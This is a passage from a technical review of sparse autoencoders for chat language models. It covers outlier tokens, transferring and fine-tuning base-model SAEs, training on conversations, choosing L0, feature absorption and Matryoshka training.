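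A few such tokens can dominate both measures if the SAE was not trained on them. Kissane and colleagues applied an SAE from the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B to the chat version. Including the outliers raised average L0 from 18 to 46 and lowered explained variance from 59% to −160%. The outliers were only 0.17% of tokens, so each must activate roughly 16,600 of the SAE's 32,768 latents to raise the average that much. That makes sense, because a very long vector makes every pre-activation large in magnitude, and about half of them are positive.

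Those SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty, but JumpReLU has the same weakness, because a threshold suited to ordinary vectors is far too low for vectors this long. TopK would hold L0 at $k$ on these tokens, so only the reconstruction would be affected.

During BatchTopK training, a few unusually long vectors can also account for most of the activations kept, because the limit applies to the whole batch rather than to each token. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, and each batch has 4,096 tokens, of which 7 are outliers. The encoder starts with random weights, so about half of an outlier's pre-activations are positive, and nearly all of these exceed the pre-activations of ordinary tokens. The 7 outliers would then account for about 115,000 of the 131,072 activations kept in the batch. Removing outliers or rescaling every vector to length one prevents this.

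The model's own replies are also harder to reconstruct than ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues had Mistral-7B Instruct answer about 50 instructions, always choosing the most likely next token. They tested an SAE trained on the same model's activations for the Pile, a large public text collection:

| Text | L0 | Explained variance | Ordinary loss | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 0.08 |
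| User prompts | 95 | 62.6% | 3.25 | −0.08 |
| Model's replies | 168 | 54.4% | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The SAE used two thirds more latents on the replies than on the Pile and still explained less of the variance. A TopK SAE cannot use more latents on harder text, so its explained variance would probably fall further. Without the SAE, the model's loss on its replies is very low because it always chose the most likely token. Inserting the SAE nearly triples this loss.

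Delta loss on user prompts is a poor measure of SAE quality. Chat training teaches a model to predict replies, not prompts, so its loss on prompts is high and an imperfect reconstruction can happen to lower it. *Gemma Scope* reports the same effect on Gemma 2 9B IT. Averaging delta loss over whole conversations mixes these uninformative values with the useful ones from the replies.

Long contexts may raise the error further. In Gemma Scope's tests on the base model Gemma 2 9B, the residual-stream error rose steeply over the first few tokens and then more slowly over the rest of the sequence. Llama Scope's SAEs also had higher error on long documents. Neither result comes from conversations, and Gemma Scope leaves multi-turn evaluation to future work.

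Published figures often leave out the most unusual tokens. Gemma Scope drops beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens from both training and evaluation, and for its chat-model SAEs it also drops the tokens that open the user's turn. McDougall and colleagues mask start, end and padding tokens when they compute metrics for Gemma Scope 2. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the Qwen Team, instead removes activation vectors of extreme length from the training data. Most of these come from the first token of a text. Measuring the reconstruction error at turn markers is therefore a sensible first step in studying what a chat model represents there.

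### Reusing a base-model SAE

A base-model SAE should work on a chat model if chat training changed the activations only slightly. Kissane and colleagues tested this on three pairs of models. For each pair they trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version, at a middle layer of the residual stream, using text from the Pile. The table shows how both SAEs performed on the chat version's activations for the Pile, without outliers:

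| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat version | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base version | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat version | 27 | 76.1% | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base version | 18 | 59.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat version | 60 | 79.1% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base version | 219 | −1,499% | 6.99 |

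These explained variances are not comparable with the FVU figures in the previous section, because Kissane and colleagues must have computed explained variance for each token and averaged the results. In the tests that included outliers, no single activation variance fits both the squared errors and the explained variances they report.

On the chat versions of Mistral and Qwen, the base SAE explains 8 to 17 percentage points less variance than the chat SAE, but it increases the model's loss by a similar or smaller amount. Chat SAEs also transfer to base models, but less well on Mistral, where the chat SAE raises the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE.

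On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's SAE failed to transfer to the chat model. On the chat model's own replies, it raised the loss to 19.45, worse than the 12.73 from replacing the activations with zeros. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the base and chat models' weights, which is far larger than usual for such a pair. Comparing the weights is a sensible check before reusing an SAE, since it takes little compute.

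The failure does not extend to later Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* tested JumpReLU SAEs from the base model Gemma 2 9B on 1,024 replies that Gemma 2 9B IT generated. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap in FVU was larger. Rescaling the chat activations to the average length of the base activations lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity slightly worse.

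The Gemma Scope team has a plausible explanation for why FVU worsens more than the loss. Chat training may mostly change how strongly the model uses existing features, and add some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. A base SAE would miss the added features, which would raise the FVU but barely affect the loss. If so, a low delta loss is poor evidence that a base SAE is adequate for studying chat behaviour, because the features it misses may be the ones of interest.

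Both comparisons probably make base SAEs look better than they are, because neither used a chat SAE trained on real conversations. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on the Pile. Gemma Scope used pretraining documents formatted as user messages in the chat template, with no replies. In Kissane and colleagues' test on Mistral's replies, the base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat SAE 54.4%, a gap of about 5 points. The chat SAE explained about 15 points less variance on the replies than on the Pile. The kind of text therefore mattered more than which version of the model the SAE came from, although the test used only 50 instructions.

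The evidence on whether SAEs trained with TopK transfer to chat models comes from the Llama Scope test described earlier, in which L0 mostly stayed steady on a chat model's conversations.

### Fine-tuning a base-model SAE

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a base-model SAE and continues training on activations from the chat model. Kissane and colleagues did this with 5 million tokens for Mistral and 2.5 million for Qwen, again using text from the Pile. They included outliers in this evaluation:

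| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base, unchanged | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Trained from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base, unchanged | 46 | −160.2% | 0.70 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base, fine-tuned | 28 | 74.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Trained from scratch | 28 | 76.2% | 0.43 |

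Fine-tuning largely fixed the outlier problem and brought both SAEs close to the ones trained from scratch. On Mistral, the fine-tuned SAE explains 4 percentage points less variance, but it uses 15 fewer latents per token, so at least part of that gap comes from its greater sparsity.

Fine-tuning the Mistral SAE took 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to train it from scratch. The number of training steps fell only tenfold, to about 19,500, because Kissane and colleagues also cut the batch size from 4,096 tokens to 256. At the original batch size, 5 million tokens would give only about 1,200 steps, which might not be enough.

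Kissane and colleagues did not fine-tune the SAE for Gemma v1 2B, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning can fix an SAE that transfers badly. They also did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch.

McDougall and colleagues used fine-tuning for every chat-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2. They took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, generated replies with the corresponding Gemma 3 model, and trained the SAEs on activations from these conversations. Training on the chat model's own replies addresses the main weakness of the earlier work.

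An SAE for a chat model can start from one trained on the base model instead of from scratch. Earlier work at Google DeepMind suggested that few latents need replacing when an SAE moves from a base model to its chat version. Starting from a trained SAE also speeds up convergence and makes it easier to reach the target L0. Each latent in the chat SAE begins as a copy of one in the base SAE, so researchers can compare the two directly.

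Starting from the base SAE could also be a drawback, because the dictionary has a fixed width and a feature that exists only in the chat model needs a latent that previously represented something else. If the base SAE's latents are all useful for reconstruction, a short fine-tuning run may free few of them for rare chat features. McDougall and colleagues' results do not settle this, since they evaluated reconstruction mainly on pretraining text and gave no separate figures for the chat SAEs.

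### Training from scratch on conversations

Researchers usually prepare training text for an SAE by joining documents and cutting the result into blocks of equal length, such as 2,048 tokens. A block can therefore start in the middle of one conversation and continue into another. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Block* that this harms SAEs for chat models, because tokens in the second conversation can attend to the unrelated first one. Their method, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), puts each conversation into the chat template and runs it through the model separately. It then mixes activations from many conversations before training the SAE.

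The theoretical argument concerns noise in the gradient $g$, which Li and colleagues measure with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{GSNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

They treat the effect of the unrelated text as an addition to the gradient that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the rest. This addition increases the variance without changing the ratio's numerator, so the ratio must fall. In the first training step on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 0.50 with FAST and 0.24 with blocks of the same conversations. For unrelated text alone to explain this difference, it would have to contribute about as much variance as everything else combined.

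Very long activation vectors may be another cause. They tend to occur at the start of a text, and running conversations separately produces more tokens there. These vectors are nearly identical to each other, so they would push the gradient in a consistent direction and raise the ratio. Li and colleagues also put 512 unrelated tokens in front of each conversation and found that the ratio fell, but this moves the conversation's first tokens away from the start as well. Their detailed measurements cover only the first 100 of about 320,000 training steps, so they are weak evidence about the rest of training.

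The reconstruction results are more useful. Li and colleagues trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 41 million tokens each, and tested them on 5,000 held-out conversations. The table gives the squared error relative to SAEs trained on blocks of text from the Pile, for layer 20 of the Llama model and layer 18 of the Qwen model:

| Chat model | SAE | Tokens | Blocks of conversations | FAST |
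|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ReLU | All | 89% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ReLU | Special | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | JumpReLU | All | 36% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | JumpReLU | Special | 16% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ReLU | All | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ReLU | Special | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | JumpReLU | All | 84% | 17% |
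| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | JumpReLU | Special | 5.9% | 1.8% |

Much of FAST's improvement, especially on special tokens, comes from training on conversations instead of ordinary text. With ReLU, keeping the conversations separate adds only a little on ordinary tokens. The paper's best-known figures, a log-scaled error of 0.65 for FAST against 5.20 for a baseline trained on the Pile, are for special tokens in the Qwen ReLU SAE. Training on blocks of conversations already reduces that error to 1.51.

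Context length does not explain FAST's gains. FAST allows conversations of up to 8,192 tokens, but 96.6% of them are no longer than 2,048. Limiting FAST to 2,048 tokens raised the error on the Llama model by about 10%, but it was still well below the error with blocks of conversations.

Training with FAST doesn't always give lower error than training on blocks of conversations. At layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a JumpReLU SAE trained with FAST had about 23 times the error of one trained on blocks. When both dictionaries were twice as wide, the FAST SAE had slightly lower error. Such a large reversal suggests that some of these runs ended at very different sparsity levels.

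Li and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient for every JumpReLU SAE, which does not guarantee the same L0. These SAEs also appear to have been barely sparse. On layer 20 of the Llama model, the JumpReLU SAE's error was about 17,000 times lower than the ReLU SAE's, a far larger gap than in any of the comparisons at equal L0. The JumpReLU SAE changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of only 0.00003. An SAE with an L0 in the usual range of 20 to 200 almost certainly could not be this accurate.

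FAST is good evidence that an SAE needs conversations in its training data to reconstruct template tokens, but weak evidence about the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The ReLU results are a more reliable indication of how much FAST helps, because those SAEs had errors closer to the normal size.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also trains BatchTopK SAEs directly on conversations, using UltraChat, a multi-turn dataset, with 4,096 latents and $k = 64$. The paper reports training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, which would be 98 steps. But the learning rate takes 100 steps to reach its full value, so the intended figure may be 200,000 steps, or about 410 million tokens.

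### How much data the latents need

An SAE can reconstruct activations well after a short training run without having learned stable latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on activations from 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. They varied only the amount of data and kept the number of training steps the same.

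On the base model Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered only slightly less of the loss than those trained on 500 million, and those trained on 25 million came very close. To compare the latents themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the 500-million-token SAE, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity, and then counted the pairs that passed a stricter similarity test. For BatchTopK, only 2% of latents passed at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

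SAEs trained on the same data from different random initializations also differ, as Delisle and Tan showed, so a perfect score is unrealistic. But the score rose from 2% to 29% while reconstruction barely changed, which shows that reconstruction is a poor indicator of whether the latents are reproducible.

Given this result, many latents in the FAST SAEs, which were trained on 41 million tokens, might be different with more data. Fine-tuning on a few million tokens is probably safer than these numbers would imply, because it starts from a dictionary already trained on hundreds of millions. However, any new chat-specific latents are learned only from the fine-tuning data.

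Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling of training activations with a method that picks activations as far as possible from those already chosen, which favours long vectors. Random sampling gave better reconstruction, but the other method gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. On chat data, favouring long vectors would probably select more beginning-of-text and template tokens, so it would help to check which tokens the method picks.

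One of the three models in the study is Qwen3-8B. The Qwen Team adds "Base" to the names of its base models, so the plain name normally refers to the chat-trained version. But all the SAEs in the study were trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, so even if the model is the chat version, the results don't show how much data an SAE needs to learn from conversations.

### Released SAEs and the choice between TopK and JumpReLU

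Public SAEs for chat models differ in their training text as well as in their design:

| Release | Chat models | Activation function | Width | L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Mistral-7B Instruct and Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one layer each | ReLU with L1 | 131,000 and 33,000 | 101 and 27 | The Pile |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 9B IT, three layers | JumpReLU | 16,000 and 131,000 | Several levels | Pretraining text in the chat template |
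| McDougall and colleagues, all layers | Gemma 3 IT, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | 16,000 and 256,000 | 10 and 100 | Fine-tuned on conversations |
| McDougall and colleagues, four layers per model | Gemma 3 IT, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 | Fine-tuned on conversations |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B, all 64 layers | TopK | 80,000 | 50 and 100 | Pretraining text |

The L0 values for Gemma Scope 2 are targets. The million-latent SAEs are available only for the residual stream, while the smaller ones also cover the outputs of the attention and feedforward sublayers.

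Six of the seven models that Qwen-Scope covers are base models. Its SAEs for the seventh, the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B, were trained on activations from text without conversations, so they may have the same trouble with replies and template tokens as Kissane and colleagues' SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 is the better choice for studying conversations if a Gemma model is suitable.

An SAE that uses JumpReLU may have been trained with a different activation function. McDougall and colleagues also released SAEs that cover several layers at once. They typically trained these with BatchTopK, which runs efficiently on their hardware, and then converted them to JumpReLU by giving each latent a threshold that keeps it active as often as it was in training.

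There is very little direct evidence on whether TopK or JumpReLU works better on a chat model. The closest comparison is Smith and colleagues' test of their frequency penalty, in which JumpReLU compared well with TopK. Li and colleagues compared JumpReLU only with ReLU. Comparing Gemma Scope 2 with Qwen-Scope would not help either, because the language models, the training text and the treatment of outliers all differ.

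The results from base models are therefore the best available guide, and in those BatchTopK and JumpReLU nearly tie. TopK's fixed number of active latents per token might be more of a disadvantage on conversations, because the replies in Kissane and colleagues' test needed many more latents than ordinary text. A fair test would be to train both designs on the same conversations at the same average L0 and report the error separately for template tokens, prompts and replies.

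## How the choice of L0 changes the features learned

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, at least when activations are sums of a few separate features. A trade-off curve does not show which value that is. An SAE trained at the wrong L0 learns latents that mix several features. If L0 is too low, the mixed latents reconstruct the activations better than correct ones would.

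### A toy model with a known L0

Their clearest evidence comes from synthetic data. The larger of their two toy models has 50 features, whose directions are at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. Each input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a random strength. Some features tend to occur together and others tend to exclude each other. Each input contains 11 features on average, and this average is called the true L0.

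Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature, at three values of L0. At an L0 of 11, every latent matched one feature. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

In a toy model, one can build the correct dictionary by hand, using the feature directions as encoder rows and decoder columns. When held to an L0 of 5, this dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88 on 100,000 inputs, while the trained SAE, whose latents mixed features, had an error of 2.73. Trained SAEs also had lower error at other L0 values below 11, so anyone choosing by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction would reject the correct dictionary.

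The smaller toy model shows how latents mix features. It has five features and a true L0 of 2, and one shared feature is correlated with the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its $k$ is an average. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the shared feature, with the same sign as the correlation. With no correlation, there was no mixing.

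Negative mixtures could be common in language models because most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, only because texts about one seldom mention the other.

### Why squared error rewards mixing

Suppose features A and B are both present, with strengths of 1 and 0.8, and the SAE can activate A's latent but not B's. If A's latent points exactly along A, the reconstruction misses all of B and the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. If A's latent is instead tilted slightly, by adding 0.1 of B's direction and rescaling to length one, the error falls to 0.49 because the latent now reconstructs a little of B.

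The tilt increases the error on other inputs, by 0.01 when A is present without B and by 0.016 when both latents are active. But it reduces the error by about 0.155 when B's latent is left out, so it lowers the average error unless the inputs where it increases the error are roughly 10 to 15 times as common as those where it reduces it. Even then, a smaller tilt can lower the average error, because halving the tilt halves the reduction but quarters the increase.

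Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this incentive, both for features at right angles and an SAE that has no biases and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding:

- With two features and one active latent, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the features if they ever occur together. The printed proof works through cases in which they do so often.
- With any number of features and any $k$, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum if some inputs have more than $k$ features present. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if training started there. The proof uses the tilt just described.

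The general theorem predicts a positive tilt for any two features that occur together, even by chance, but in the small toy model, features did not mix unless they were correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the tilt becomes negative for features that exclude each other, but this doesn't follow from their formula, which depends on the product of two positive strengths.

The difference probably comes from the decoder bias, which the theorems leave out. A bias can add to every reconstruction the average amount of the present features that the active latents leave out. Tilting A's latent towards B then helps only if B is present but left out more often than usual when A is present, and tilting it away helps if this happens less often than usual. The mixtures would then have the same sign as the correlation.

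The general theorem implies that the incentive to mix features remains in a TopK SAE even when $k$ equals the true L0. With $k = 11$, the SAE has too few active latents for every input with 12 or more features, even if the average is 11. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can avoid this by using more latents on some inputs than on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested BatchTopK but not TopK, although they expect their results to apply to TopK as well.

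### Why starting too low is hard to undo

An SAE's L0 can change during training, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether starting at the wrong value does lasting harm to the learned features. They trained two SAEs on the larger toy model, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. Both L0s moved steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but many latents in the SAE that started at 2 were still wrong at the end.

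When L0 is too low, training refines the mixtures of features in the latents because they lower the reconstruction error. By the time L0 reaches 11, the latents are in a local minimum that small steps cannot easily leave. When L0 is too high, training does not push the latents as strongly towards one particular set of mixtures. Longer training at the correct L0 might undo more of the mixing, since 5,000 steps is only a sixth of the run.

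Llama Scope's training schedule and Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe already go in the safer direction, since both start with far too many active latents.

### Decoder similarity

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that does not depend on them. They use the average overlap between decoder columns:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

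The sum covers all $\binom{M}{2} = M(M-1)/2$ pairs of the $M$ latents, and the cosine is 0 for columns at right angles and 1 for columns in the same direction. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their columns overlap. For example, two latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature and are otherwise at right angles have a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

In the larger toy model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the 50 features shared only 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped.

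Light mixing is hard to detect this way. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained 0.1 of one shared feature, this average would rise by only about a tenth. The measure is therefore more useful for identifying a bad L0 than for choosing between two reasonable ones, which is how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it.

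JumpReLU SAEs trained on the toy data with Anthropic's recipe also had the lowest $c_{dec}$ near an L0 of 11. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, so the recipe partly led to the correct L0 without careful tuning of the coefficient. The toy data may make this unusually easy. When a correct latent's feature is absent, its pre-activation is zero, so many thresholds select the same inputs. Latents in real SAEs have false positives, which make the gap between pre-activations with and without the feature less clear.

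### The L0 values that language models favour

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply at low L0, as in the toy model. The rise began just below an L0 of about 200, also the L0 at which sparse probing (detecting known concepts from a few latents) worked best. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, however, $c_{dec}$ was nearly flat over a long range above 200, and its minimum fell somewhere in that range.

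On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The two behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU lost much less probing accuracy at high L0.

Having a separate threshold for each latent may explain this tolerance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly inputs project onto the decoder columns of BatchTopK SAEs. Most projections were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, a sign of less mixing, but a separate group of projections was very large. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. In the JumpReLU SAEs, thresholds varied more from latent to latent at higher L0.

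The same researchers found that most public SAEs with an L0 listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100. They conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

### Whether a language model has a correct L0

That conclusion assumes that a language model's activations, like the toy data, consist of linear features that are nearly at right angles, with a definite number present on each token. The toy results still hold when feature directions overlap somewhat, but the assumption of linearity is less secure. Language models represent some concepts as circles instead of single directions, and it is unclear how many latents each of these concepts should count as.

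The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at this L0, the latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this effect feature hedging and describe it as a general fault of SAEs with fewer latents than there are correlated features. It gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Squared error is again the cause, because a latent that includes part of a missing correlated feature reduces the average error.

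Language-model SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so they probably mix some features at any L0. The "correct" L0 for a given width is then the one that mixes features least. This definition is weaker than one that requires no mixing, but it still gives a reason to prefer one L0 over another.

Different tests on Gemma 2 2B also favour different values:

| Test | SAE design | Layers | Favoured L0 |
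|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | BatchTopK | 12 | About 200 |
| Decoder similarity, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | JumpReLU | 12 | 250 to 300 |
| SAEBench's range of tests | Seven designs | 12 | 50 to 150 |
| Detecting a word's first letter | JumpReLU | 0 to 12 | 25 to 50 |
| Detecting a word's first letter | JumpReLU | 13 to 25 | 50 to 100 |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reported the first-letter results in *A is for Absorption*, after testing Gemma Scope's SAEs. They warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, because the best value varied by letter. Still, the values are well below 200 and concern the same model. The features of a language model probably have no common L0, and the tests probably also reward different things, since a latent is a good detector only if it avoids both false alarms and misses, and L0 affects those errors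 in opposite ways.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that latents for a word's first letter gave few false alarms but missed many words in SAEs with a low L0, and missed fewer words but gave more false alarms in SAEs with a high L0. *SynthSAEBench*, later work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reproduces this pattern with known features. An L0 of 25 suited most of its SAE designs, although its data have a true L0 of 34. Its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so this agrees with the prediction that a narrow SAE should use a lower L0.

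There is good evidence that a very low L0 damages latents, from a clear mechanism, toy models and two language models. The evidence that the right L0 is 200 is much weaker and comes from a few layers of small base models.

### Feature absorption

A low L0 also causes feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific latent represents its content instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found an example in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent activates on words that start with S, detecting them with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short", which has its own latent.

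The model's activation for "short" still contains the information that the word starts with S. The "short" latent's decoder column is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active on this word, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had almost no effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its decoder column.

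Absorption happens because the word "short" always starts with S. If "short" and "starts with S" had separate latents, both would have to activate on the word. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two features' directions, it can represent both by itself, and the reconstruction is the same with one fewer active latent.

An L1 or L0 penalty rewards this saving directly. TopK has no penalty, but it has a limited number of places, and a latent that does the work of two leaves a place for another. The numerical example in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof for two features shows the effect, although they present it as ordinary mixing. Read feature 1 as "starts with S" and feature 2 as "short". Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, neither appears on the rest, and every strength is 1. With $k = 1$, the options are:

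| First latent | Second latent | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0.4 |
| 60:40 mixture of features 1 and 2 | Feature 2 | 0.154 |
| Feature 1 | Sum of features 1 and 2 | 0 |

The last row shows absorption. When both features are present, the second latent's pre-activation is 1.41 and the first's is 1, so TopK keeps the second latent and drops the first, which is the general one. The reconstruction is perfect, but anyone using the first latent to find words that start with S would miss "short". With a larger $k$, TopK can keep both latents, and there is less to gain from absorption.

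To measure absorption, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify a word's first letter from the activations. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the main latents for that letter. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed towards the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

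The absorption rate was higher in Gemma Scope SAEs with lower L0 and in those with 65,000 latents instead of 16,000. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained, including TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B, and in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they examined. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents absorb the feature together. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

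A narrower SAE has more hedging and a wider one has more absorption, so changing the width cannot fix both faults. Raising L0 reduces absorption but causes more false alarms.

### Matryoshka training

The main remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, described earlier. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train it with one error term for each nested group of latents:

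$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is the AuxK loss for dead latents. Their experiments on Gemma 2 2B used group sizes $\mathcal{M}$ of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK chooses the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each reconstruction uses those within its group.

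Suppose "starts with S" is latent 500 and "short" is latent 20,000. The three smallest groups do not include the "short" latent, so if latent 500 failed to activate on "short", their reconstructions would lack the "starts with S" direction and three of the five error terms would rise. Absorption still lowers the error in the two larger groups, but it no longer lowers the total error. This protection against absorption is weaker when both latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other.

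On layer 12 of the base model, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Removing nine tenths of the absorption is worth losing two points of explained variance. The language model's loss with the reconstruction inserted was comparable at higher L0, so what Matryoshka SAEs fail to reconstruct may have little effect on the model's predictions. Training took about 50% longer. The absorption figures cover only first letters, which have an unusually clear hierarchy, but the same paper shows the effect in a model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE, a latent for female words stopped activating on "Lily" once that name had its own latent, while a Matryoshka SAE kept a general latent that activated on the name.

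The smallest groups in a Matryoshka SAE are themselves narrow SAEs, so they should still be prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso use their analysis of hedging to propose a modified Matryoshka SAE. *SynthSAEBench* found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents died, and that a separate auxiliary loss for each group only partly fixed this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nothing in the method ensures that the same useful features reappear in another training run or at another L0.

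Raising L0 has some of the same effects as Matryoshka training, which may be why the Matryoshka advantage in SAEBench often disappeared at high L0. Matryoshka training is most useful at an L0 of 40 to 100, where few enough latents are active to read one by one.

### Choosing L0 in practice

The most reliable approach is to train several SAEs that differ only in L0, for example at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and compute $c_{dec}$ for each. An L0 in the range where $c_{dec}$ rises steeply is too low. Above that range, linear probes for a few concepts relevant to the project can help choose among the remaining values, and SAEs with a lower L0 are easier to interpret. The comparison should use the width and layer planned for the final SAE. Narrow SAEs take less compute to test, but their best L0 is likely to be too low for a wide one.

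How to set L0 depends on the design:

- With TopK, $k$ should be somewhat above the average number of features expected, because tokens with more features cannot use extra latents. Starting with a larger $k$ and lowering it avoids the damage from a low start.
- With BatchTopK, $k$ can equal the desired average. It is the simplest design for comparing L0 values, but a very high $k$ harms it more than JumpReLU.
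- With JumpReLU, a target-L0 penalty or an automatic controller makes the comparison easier than adjusting $\lambda$ by hand. If the results leave a wide range of values open, the higher end is safer than it would be for BatchTopK. The penalty should bring L0 down gradually, without pushing it below the target on the way.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the best L0 automatically by changing L0 during training and following the slope of $c_{dec}$. This worked well on toy models, but on language models it needed so much tuning that it saved little effort. Because $c_{dec}$ responds slowly to a change in L0, the search can easily set L0 too low and leave the SAE with mixed features that it cannot separate later.

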